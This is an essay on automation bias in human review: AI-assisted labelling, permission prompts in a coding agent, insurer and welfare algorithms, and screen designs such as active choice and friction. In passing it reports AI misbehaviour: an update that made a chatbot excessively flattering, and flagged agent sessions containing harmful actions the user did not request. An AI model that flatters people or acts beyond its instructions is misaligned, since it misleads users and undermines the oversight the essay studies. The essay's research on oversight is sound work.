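The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Only 63% of the first group's answers were correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was 3 points, the same as in the labels. When they trained it on random labels of which 53% were "sad", it called every set sad. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best guess is always the most common label. Random errors can therefore do harm, because a model trained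 on uninformative labels can learn to always give a label that is only slightly more common.

When people replaced the classifier in the chain, the bias did not grow. Participants also changed their answers less often when they disagreed with other people (11% of disagreements) than when they disagreed with the classifier (33%).

Participants' views moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the classifier's 65% within a single session, compared with the tenth of the distance per round assumed in the earlier retraining example. But they saw the ambiguous faces for only half a second, which gave them little to base an opinion on, so reviewers who can study a file would presumably drift more slowly. The experiment also covered only one round of the feedback loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the new participants' answers.

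Learning from a machine can also help. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was drifting to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After working with one that guessed too high, they guessed higher too. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, both algorithms had equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had affected them more. Asking reviewers whether the system sways them would therefore probably miss some of its effect.

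### Models trained on assisted labels

A more direct way to test whether suggestions spoil training data is to train one model on labels that people made with suggestions and another on labels they made without them, then compare the models. *Accurate weed detection in UAV grassland images* did this for a program that finds weeds in drone photographs. On test images that people had labelled entirely by hand, the model trained on assisted labels scored 0.722 and the other 0.725, where 1 is perfect. This comparison needs hand-made test labels because assisted ones could have favoured the first model, as they favoured GPT-4 in the New York study.

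*Semi-supervised Label Generation for 3D Multi-modal MRI Bone Tumor Segmentation* compared two models that outline tumours in scans, one trained on experts' labels and the other on AI-assisted labels. Three experts, who did not know which model had produced which outline, preferred the second model's in 109 of 180 choices (61%). Both results support pre-annotation, at least for tasks in which the labeller can see the object and check its outline. They don't show what happens when the label depends on a definition or an opinion, the case in which people in the emissions and vaccination studies were most likely to accept the machine's answer.

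Labels that no person corrects are worse. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, used a model to label its training images. The model's labels matched people's on 66% of the test images, but on only 22% of those that people had marked "none". Classifiers trained on the model's labels had the same weakness. They scored 71.0% against model-made labels and 64.4% against human ones, so a developer without human labels would have overestimated their accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. In *Taurus* (2026), a study of machine-made labels for CT scans, models trained on those labels also performed much worse than models trained on human ones.

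Most pre-annotation falls between these cases, because people correct some of the machine's labels and keep others. Developers increasingly show annotators which labels to check. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested an interface that marked a model's confidence in the position of each box it had drawn around an object. Annotators who saw the marks edited the boxes marked as fairly certain less often than annotators who didn't see them. This is a sensible use of their time if the model's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the model's confident mistakes are the ones most likely to enter the next training set uncorrected.

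## Approval records from deployed systems

Companies and public agencies have far more records of people accepting a machine's answers than any experiment could produce, but they seldom know which of those answers were right. Anthropic has published both approval rates and a test with a known wrong answer for Claude Code, its agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

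In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. It can also set out a plan for a whole task and wait for the user to accept it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

A permission prompt works much like a pre-filled answer, because the command is already written and approving it takes one keypress. It is not strictly a default, since nothing runs until the user agrees.

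In the yes/no model, 97% approval is consistent with both careful and careless review. The comparison with plans is more informative. If people reject only what they have judged, users must have judged at least 39% of plans and at least 3% of prompts. They could have judged far more prompts and approved them, since most commands are routine. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for changes. Part of the gap between 3% and 39% therefore comes from what users are asked rather than how carefully they answer.

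Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow programs such as the Python interpreter, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% approval rate covers only the remaining prompts. If users have mostly exempted routine commands, those prompts deserve more scrutiny than average, and approving nearly all of them looks more careless. But people who kept their prompts may be more careful than those who switched them off.

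In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experience also changes how people supervise. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic's study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, put the share at over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Some of them may have stopped checking each step because they were watching the work as a whole.

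### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

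If everyone who judged the command would have refused it, the following rate for this wrong answer was 0.86 overall, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.95 as sessions went on. The highest estimate from the radiology experiments was 0.63. Adding reviewers as a remedy would require many people. If testers act independently, about 16 would have to see the same command for a 90% chance that at least one refuses. At the 5% refusal rate seen late in sessions, it would take 45.

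If the testers' answers were used as training labels, 86 out of 100 would approve the dangerous command, so a system that learns the most common label would keep proposing it.

The setting may have made testers less careful than developers are at work. They had no files of their own to lose, and someone who assumes a test environment is disposable might knowingly approve a destructive command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they had no long history with the agent to make them complacent.

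Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether one person in seven reliably catches such commands or everyone catches one in seven of them. The study also had no comparison group that was simply asked whether the command was dangerous, so it cannot distinguish testers who did not read the prompt from those who read it and did not recognise the danger.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. People who click through prompts quickly may get through more of them, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers had seen that many, or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

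Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check by default, so poor results for human reviewers supported its decision. However, Simon Willison, a software developer who has often warned about the risks of coding agents, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" in a commentary with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He also asked for independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

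Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because the sessions were already suspicious, the figure doesn't measure how common such harm is in ordinary use, but it shows that users failed to stop some harmful actions in their own projects.

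### Unemployment profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A caseworker interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

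Caseworkers could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures cited by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This looks like nationwide rubber-stamping, although HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied why caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm rarely overruled it, using interviews, documents and statistics. They found that this was partly because of policy and working conditions in the job centres, and that caseworkers had ways of getting around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

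The override rate therefore misses some disagreement. A caseworker who thinks someone belongs in profile II could record a different answer to the question about obstacles, then accept the profile the computer produces. The log records an accepted default, even though the caseworker made a judgment. As training data, this record may be worse than one from a caseworker who simply clicked through, because it pairs the caseworker's preferred outcome with an inaccurate description of the person, and a model would learn the wrong connection between the two.

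Poland abandoned the system in 2019 because its Constitutional Tribunal found that the government had introduced it by an improper legal procedure, not because of the low override rate.

### Bulk denials at a health insurer

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has a system called PxDx that checks whether Cigna considers the test or treatment on a claim acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. In 2023, ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

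Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 denials, or about 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

The system's finances help explain why. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only because nobody reviewed them individually.

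Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few of the mistakes would come to light. One patient who did appeal was himself a doctor. Cigna had denied coverage for his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, calling it medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, quotes the company as saying that only a small subset of services goes through this review. PxDx applies a fixed list, and many of the claims it flagged may well have fallen outside Cigna's policy, so a fast denial was not necessarily wrong. But a doctor's signature on a batch of 50 claims adds no evidence about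 any individual claim.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors use the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

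The plaintiffs' account is still an allegation, which a court assumes to be true at this stage. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* describes the ruling as generally preliminary. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about the algorithm after Cigna presented evidence that it had not used PxDx on their cases.

The case had not gone to trial by August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Only two named plaintiffs remained. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would file their arguments for a class action on 29 October 2026. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

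### A reason for saying no

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next. Its training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained them. Officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one.

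This rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, as the locked field did in the tax experiment. A supervisor can also criticise the written explanation, and that risk is much like the penalty for overruling the algorithm in the bail model. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since reasons for rejections can help the ministry find faults in the tool. But it doesn't record why officials accept recommendations.

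The Home Office described the tool more modestly in evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It said that the rules recommend what the next action to consider *could* be, and save staff from searching for the next case. Frequent acceptance would be less worrying for a tool that only orders a queue.

The acceptance rate does not appear to be public, so the rule's effect on officials is unknown. Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint also covers a second tool, concerning the electronic monitoring of migrants. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, reports that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully.

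### Screeners and judges who overrule the score

The best evidence that reviewers can keep using their own judgment at work comes from a fault in the risk-scoring tool used by the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there use the score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed the wrong score for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

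The fault worked somewhat like a planted error. If screeners had merely followed the displayed score, they would have made the same decision on any two calls that showed the same score, whatever the correct scores were. Their decisions differed, so they were using something besides the score. The comparison is less clean than an experiment because the fault did not affect calls at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so the score did influence them.

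Judges depart from risk scores even more freely. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky and found that judges relied on the score less over time, which is the opposite of approval fatigue.

Overruling a tool often does not improve the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Even the bad overrides would be informative for a system meant to predict what judges think, but most overrides would be noise for a system meant to predict who will reoffend.

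Judges also respond to the recommendation itself. Alex Albright, another economist, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from blame if the defendant went on to offend. McLaughlin and Spiess included the same motive in their model.

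Frequent overrides can be automatic too. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were of little use, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who has seen many pointless warnings may dismiss the next one unread. Overriding is the quick way to finish a prescription, just as approving is the quick way for a programmer to finish a task, so a high rate of either is weak evidence of judgment.

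### Information, authority and time

The hotline screeners took the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit what they knew. Cigna's doctors reportedly saw no patient records, so they had nothing to check the system's answer against. But information alone does not seem to be enough, since Polish caseworkers interviewed the person they were profiling and still hardly ever changed the result.

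People's authority to override the system may explain part of that difference. Judges clearly have the power to depart from a risk score, while the Polish rules made changes difficult. Yet the hotline screeners made some overrides even though these required a supervisor's approval. A moderate obstacle probably discourages people with a vague doubt more than people with a specific reason to think the score is wrong.

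Lack of time is the obvious explanation for the Cigna figures, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It explains less about the coding study, because a tester could have read the dangerous command in a few seconds. But each prompt interrupted the task the tester was trying to complete. By contrast, deciding whether to investigate a call is the screener's task, with or without a score on the screen.

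The machine's answers also differed in quality. After dozens of harmless commands, a tester has good reason to expect another one and to pay less attention, as in Caplin and Martin's model. Risk scores, by contrast, are often visibly wrong about individual people.

These cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. In Christiano's scheme, a reviewer who receives the whole file and has an afternoon to decide would be like a hotline screener or a judge. A reviewer who is interrupted during other work would be more like a user facing a permission prompt, and could dismiss the question in a second even if consultations were rare.

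### When acceptance trains the model

PxDx is a fixed list, so the doctors' approvals did not change how it handled later claims. Many code-completion products, however, learn from acceptance. The clearest case is Cursor's Tab model, which receives a reward when a programmer accepts its suggestion. Cursor reported in 2025 that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers, but a rising acceptance rate does not by itself mean that a system has learned to give more good answers.

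GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, explained in *The road to better completions* (2025) that aiming only for a high acceptance rate would favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore also measures how many of the suggested characters programmers accept and keep. If a programmer carelessly accepts a suggestion and deletes it ten minutes later, the deletion corrects the record. Approval records in oversight are rarely corrected this way, because a reviewer who has closed a case has no reason to reopen it.

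OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledged that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

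Unlike accepting a default, giving a thumbs-up requires the user to act. Those users may have judged the answers and liked them, but the training signal still went wrong, because liking an answer is different from thinking it sound. Accepted defaults have the same weakness, and the user may also not have judged the answer at all.

The usual checks did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. OpenAI later said it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and would add tests for flattery.

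*When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article about using language models to sort research proposals for ethics committees, argues more generally that adding human reviewers can make a system worse, because reviewers rely on the model too much and the model learns to please them. The article includes no measurements, but the coding study provides a real example of over-reliance, and OpenAI's update provides one of a model learning to please people.

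Anthropic says it analysed real Claude Code sessions only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. It does not say whether it uses permission clicks as labels. If it did, nearly all the labels would be approvals, and the 13.6% result suggests that many of those would be weak evidence that a command was safe. Rejections might also be weak evidence that a command was dangerous. Users reject 30 prompts in a thousand. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and users refused such prompts as often as the testers did, only about one rejection in 220 would concern a dangerous command.

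### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can disregard or reverse an output and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

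Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can understand the bias and still approve the next prompt without reading it. Article 14 requires more in one area, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both start from the match the system proposed, so they may repeat its mistake, as labellers do when they see the same suggested label.

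The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are made solely by automated processing. A company could avoid the restriction by employing someone to approve everything, so the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful and not a token gesture. Under their guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

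According to ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors did not look at the relevant data, so they would fail this test, though European law did not apply to them. The coding testers would be harder to classify. They had the authority to refuse the command, presumably had the competence, and could see it on the screen, but most of them approved it. Rules about what reviewers are able to do cannot establish how these testers actually reviewed the command.

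Courts have also begun to examine how human review works in practice. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was not much more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Near-total agreement with the score therefore counted as a sign that the decision was automated, although careful loan officers could have left the same record.

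## Trials of active choice, answering first and friction

European law sets out what reviewers must be able to do, but their behavior depends partly on the design of the screen. A designer who wants fewer thoughtless approvals can remove the default, ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the system's, make responding take more effort, or show the system's evidence without its conclusion. Researchers have tested versions of all four, though more often on savers and doctors than on people who oversee AI.

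### Making people choose

Active choice has no default, so a person must select an answer to go on. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that used this design by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only 5% failed to return it. The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line, and anyone who did not call stayed out of the plan.

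After three months in the job, 69% of employees hired under the old system had joined, against 41% of those hired under the new one. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. So the form mainly brought forward a decision that many people would have made later. The deadline did not seem to make choices more erratic, since savings rates among people of similar age, sex, marital status and pay varied less under the old system than they did among later recruits after 30 months. This was not a randomised trial, though, and the switch from paper to telephone may itself have discouraged some people from joining.

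Active choice looked promising for organ donation too. In Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 experiment, agreement was 37 percentage points higher when people had to choose than when they had to opt in. California and New York rewrote their forms to ask for a yes or no. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, tested whether the change works when the decision is real. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor register and let 1,043 residents change their status. Some saw a single box to tick, and others had to pick one of two answers.

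Of the 377 people who were not yet registered, 27% signed up. Having to answer yes or no lowered the rate by 2 to 4 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment might have missed a true effect of less than about 14 points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 37 points. Kessler and Roth also compared registrations before and after three states changed their forms, and the combined effect was close to zero.

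Kessler and Roth's result casts some doubt on the 2003 figures, including the 0.4 following rate derived from them, because people in the 2003 experiment only imagined the decision. Kessler and Roth could not check the finding that 82% agreed when donating was the default, since American law requires donors to opt in.

The two studies are consistent if active choice mainly helps people who would otherwise put a decision off. The employees with a telephone number could postpone calling for years, whereas both versions of the donation form presented the question to people who were already filling in a form. A reviewer who has opened a consulted case is in much the same position as those people, so the main benefit that Carroll and colleagues measured probably does not carry over to review.

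A forced answer may still leave a clearer record. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who had not registered. 38% said yes when that person had left a box blank, compared with 27% when the person had selected "no". An untouched field in a review log is similarly ambiguous.

Carroll and colleagues also describe when a default is better than active choice. Active choice works well when people's needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate. It works less well when people lack the knowledge to decide, and it takes everyone's time, possibly at a bad moment. In oversight, a reviewer who cannot judge a case will still have to click something, so the form should include "I can't tell" as an answer.

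### A click is not a decision

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried active choice on medical assistants. In three clinics, software checked whether each patient was due for a flu vaccine and made an assistant accept or cancel an order. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) compared these clinics with eight others and found that the prompt raised the vaccination rate by 9.5 percentage points.

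The same health system used the prompt for cancer screening. *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors' orders rose by 22 percentage points for breast cancer screening and 14 for colorectal screening. But the share of patients who completed a test within a year rose by only 0.1 points for breast cancer and 1.0 for colorectal cancer, differences that chance could easily explain. Unlike a flu vaccine, which a patient can get before leaving the clinic, a colonoscopy takes another appointment and an unpleasant day of preparation.

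The assistant made an active choice, but the design gave the doctor a default. When the assistant accepted, the software prepared an order for the doctor to sign. Some of the increase in orders may have come from doctors signing what was already there. A company would recreate this problem if it had one reviewer choose freely and a second confirm the result.

Active choice has not always worked, even for orders. A similar prompt for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) increased prescribing only when doctors also learned how they compared with their peers, according to the systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

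Two earlier results are more discouraging for AI oversight. The emissions experiment made participants choose, yet most accepted the figures that broke the definitions. Claude Code's permission prompts also required a choice, and most testers approved the dangerous command. Reviewers still see a suggestion when the default is removed, and they can accept it just as thoughtlessly.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

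A designer can hide the suggestion until the reviewer has committed to an answer. Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for designs like this, which interrupt a quick habitual response so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

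Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. The forcing designs showed the same suggestion in one of three ways:

- *Answering first*: people gave an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- *Waiting*: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *On demand*: the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button to see it.

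| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Chose the right one | Chose the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The rate of following wrong suggestions cannot exceed the share of people who chose the AI's answer, so forcing lowered this upper limit from 0.64 to 0.48. This is a real improvement, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The improvement also would not be enough for a model that learns the most common label. With about ten options, a wrong answer can be the most common without a majority, and on average people still chose the AI's wrong answer more often than the correct one (48% against 27%).

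Across all questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, with forcing people must have found the right ingredient less often when the AI had named it, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The designs apparently made people more independent of the AI but no better at telling good suggestions from bad.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. A required first answer may be no more effective than a short wait, though the groups were too small to detect a moderate difference.

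Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort and from 3% to about 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier step of finding the right ingredient. So forcing seems to get most people to look at the plate, but not necessarily to work through a harder comparison.

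Participants found the forcing designs more complex than those that showed the suggestion immediately. Those who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its review screen based on reviewers' preferences may therefore choose the one that encourages the most rubber-stamping.

### Experts who answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise what they had recorded.

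When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was larger for borderline cases. The AI flagged a finding if its estimate was at least 60%, but findings with estimates of 59% and 61% should look much alike on the X-ray. The reporting rate jumped by 24 percentage points at that threshold among radiologists who saw the flags at once, compared with 11 points among those who answered first. The radiologists who answered first changed so few answers that most of their 11-point jump was probably due to something other than the flags.

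On findings where radiologists usually agree, which makes the answer treated as correct most reliable, early flags helped a little when they were right (96% accuracy against 94%) and hurt a little when they were wrong (62% against 66%). If the radiologists who answered first are a fair stand-in for unaided ones, the following rate for wrong flags was only about 0.06. This is far below the rates for mammograms, but the estimate is rough because so few people took part. Early flags had the least effect on findings that need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more closely anyway.

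Answering first did not take longer. Both groups spent just over three minutes per image on average, though individuals varied so widely that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Every finding on the form started at "no", so answers given before seeing the AI were independent of the AI but still subject to the form's default. The radiologists did override this default, marking twice as many findings as the reference answers contained. But a designer who hides the system's answer and preselects "no problem" is still replacing one default with another.

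### Anchoring on one's own answer

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate (94% against 90%). People who have recorded an opinion may look for reasons to keep it, and reopening a finished case takes effort. These radiologists were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI's advice as less useful.

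Laypeople seem more willing to revise, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did in a third of their disagreements with the classifier.

Stubbornness is a serious drawback in a hospital, where the patient needs the best final answer, but it matters less in counterfactual oversight because the first answer is the one worth training on. The system can store that answer as the label and record the revised one separately. If the two sides disagree, a different person can settle the case, as in Meta's workflow, so nobody has to overrule themselves.

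Showing the system's answer after every file also has a drawback, because reviewers will gradually learn to predict it, as people in Green and Chen's Update condition apparently did. Withholding all the answers until the end of a batch would slow this, and never showing them would prevent it, but reviewers would then lose the chance to learn from their own mistakes.

### Which way friction pushes

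Friction is effort or delay that a designer deliberately adds to an action. Its effect depends on which action it is added to. Suppose accepting a default takes *a* seconds, rejecting it takes *r* seconds, and a reviewer would spend up to *v* extra seconds to record what they really think. A reviewer who believes the default is wrong will reject it only if *v* > *r* − *a*, and one who believes it is right will accept it only if *v* > *a* − *r*.

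| | Accept (*a*) | Reject (*r*) | Who records the opposite of their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click default | 1 s | 40 s | Doubters with *v* of 39 s or less |
| Reason required for both answers | 40 s | 40 s | Nobody |
| Long wait before accepting | 61 s | 40 s | Believers with *v* of 21 s or less |

Friction biases the choice between accepting and rejecting only when one takes more effort than the other, and the bias is toward the easier one. Making approval slow and rejection quick would catch more errors, but it would also fill the training data with rejections by people who had no objection.

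Changing a default can change what clinicians order. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, cites a study in which a hospital changed its default so that doctors would order a platelet count after a transfusion. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the hospital reversed the default, though the doctors' views about platelet counts presumably stayed the same throughout.

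However, a convenient default does not change what people do if they already act as it suggests. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* examines a new default that sharply reduced the keystrokes needed for a prescription in line with national recommendations. Such prescriptions immediately became more common at the site where they had been rare, but hardly changed at the site where most doctors already wrote them. There, the default just saved typing. Pre-filling a review form is likewise harmless when reviewers would have agreed with the answer after reading.

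The extra work of rejecting a suggested answer is often there for sensible reasons. For example, the Home Office requires officials to explain rejections, and people in the emissions experiment had to type corrections.

A designer can remove this bias toward approval by asking for a reason for approvals as well as rejections. But rejecting is still harder if only rejections go to a supervisor, so the supervisor would also have to read a sample of the approvals.

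### What friction buys

Making every answer take equal effort to record helps reviewers who have formed a view to enter it, but does not by itself persuade anyone to form one. A compulsory wait might, because skipping the file then saves less time. If the accept button stays locked for a minute, a reviewer who skips a one-minute file saves no time. However, the reviewer can still spend that minute looking at a phone, and a one-minute lock does little to encourage reading a file that takes half an hour.

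The timing of the wait probably matters. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people waited 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion, so they had only the meal to look at. A locked accept button leaves the suggestion on the screen during the wait, and people may use the time to find support for it, as Recchia and colleagues suspect their researchers did over 20 minutes. The meal experiment therefore supports delaying the suggestion but provides little evidence about delaying approval.

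*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of randomised trials in primary care, found modest improvements in how well clinicians documented their work, but less consistent effects on what they ordered. Requiring reviewers to give reasons may likewise produce fuller records without changing their decisions, especially once they have a stock sentence to paste. Genuine reasons are still valuable as training data, as written assessments were in Ye and Benton's experiments.

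A confirmation step, such as ticking "I have checked this answer", is the easiest form of friction to add. It is probably also the weakest, since the tax experiment that tested one found mixed results.

### Prompts that people stop noticing

People get used to interruptions. An earlier version of the Pennsylvania vaccine prompt went to doctors as well as medical assistants. Vaccination rose by 6.6 points, but the doctors reported alert fatigue, and staff were unsure who was supposed to respond. Kim and colleagues report that the later version, sent only to medical assistants, did better, with a 9.5-point gain from a much higher starting level (about 51% instead of 18%). The two versions ran in different clinics, so the comparison is loose, but it seems better to send a prompt only to the people clearly responsible for responding than to send it to everyone.

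Kim and colleagues studied the vaccine prompt only in its first season, so it is unknown whether its effect faded over the years. They did find that vaccination rates fell during the day. Across all clinics and years, about 44% of patients with early appointments got the vaccine, compared with 32% at 4 p.m. The rate recovered slightly after noon, perhaps because staff had eaten lunch. In the clinics with the prompt, rates were higher at every hour but still fell as the day went on.

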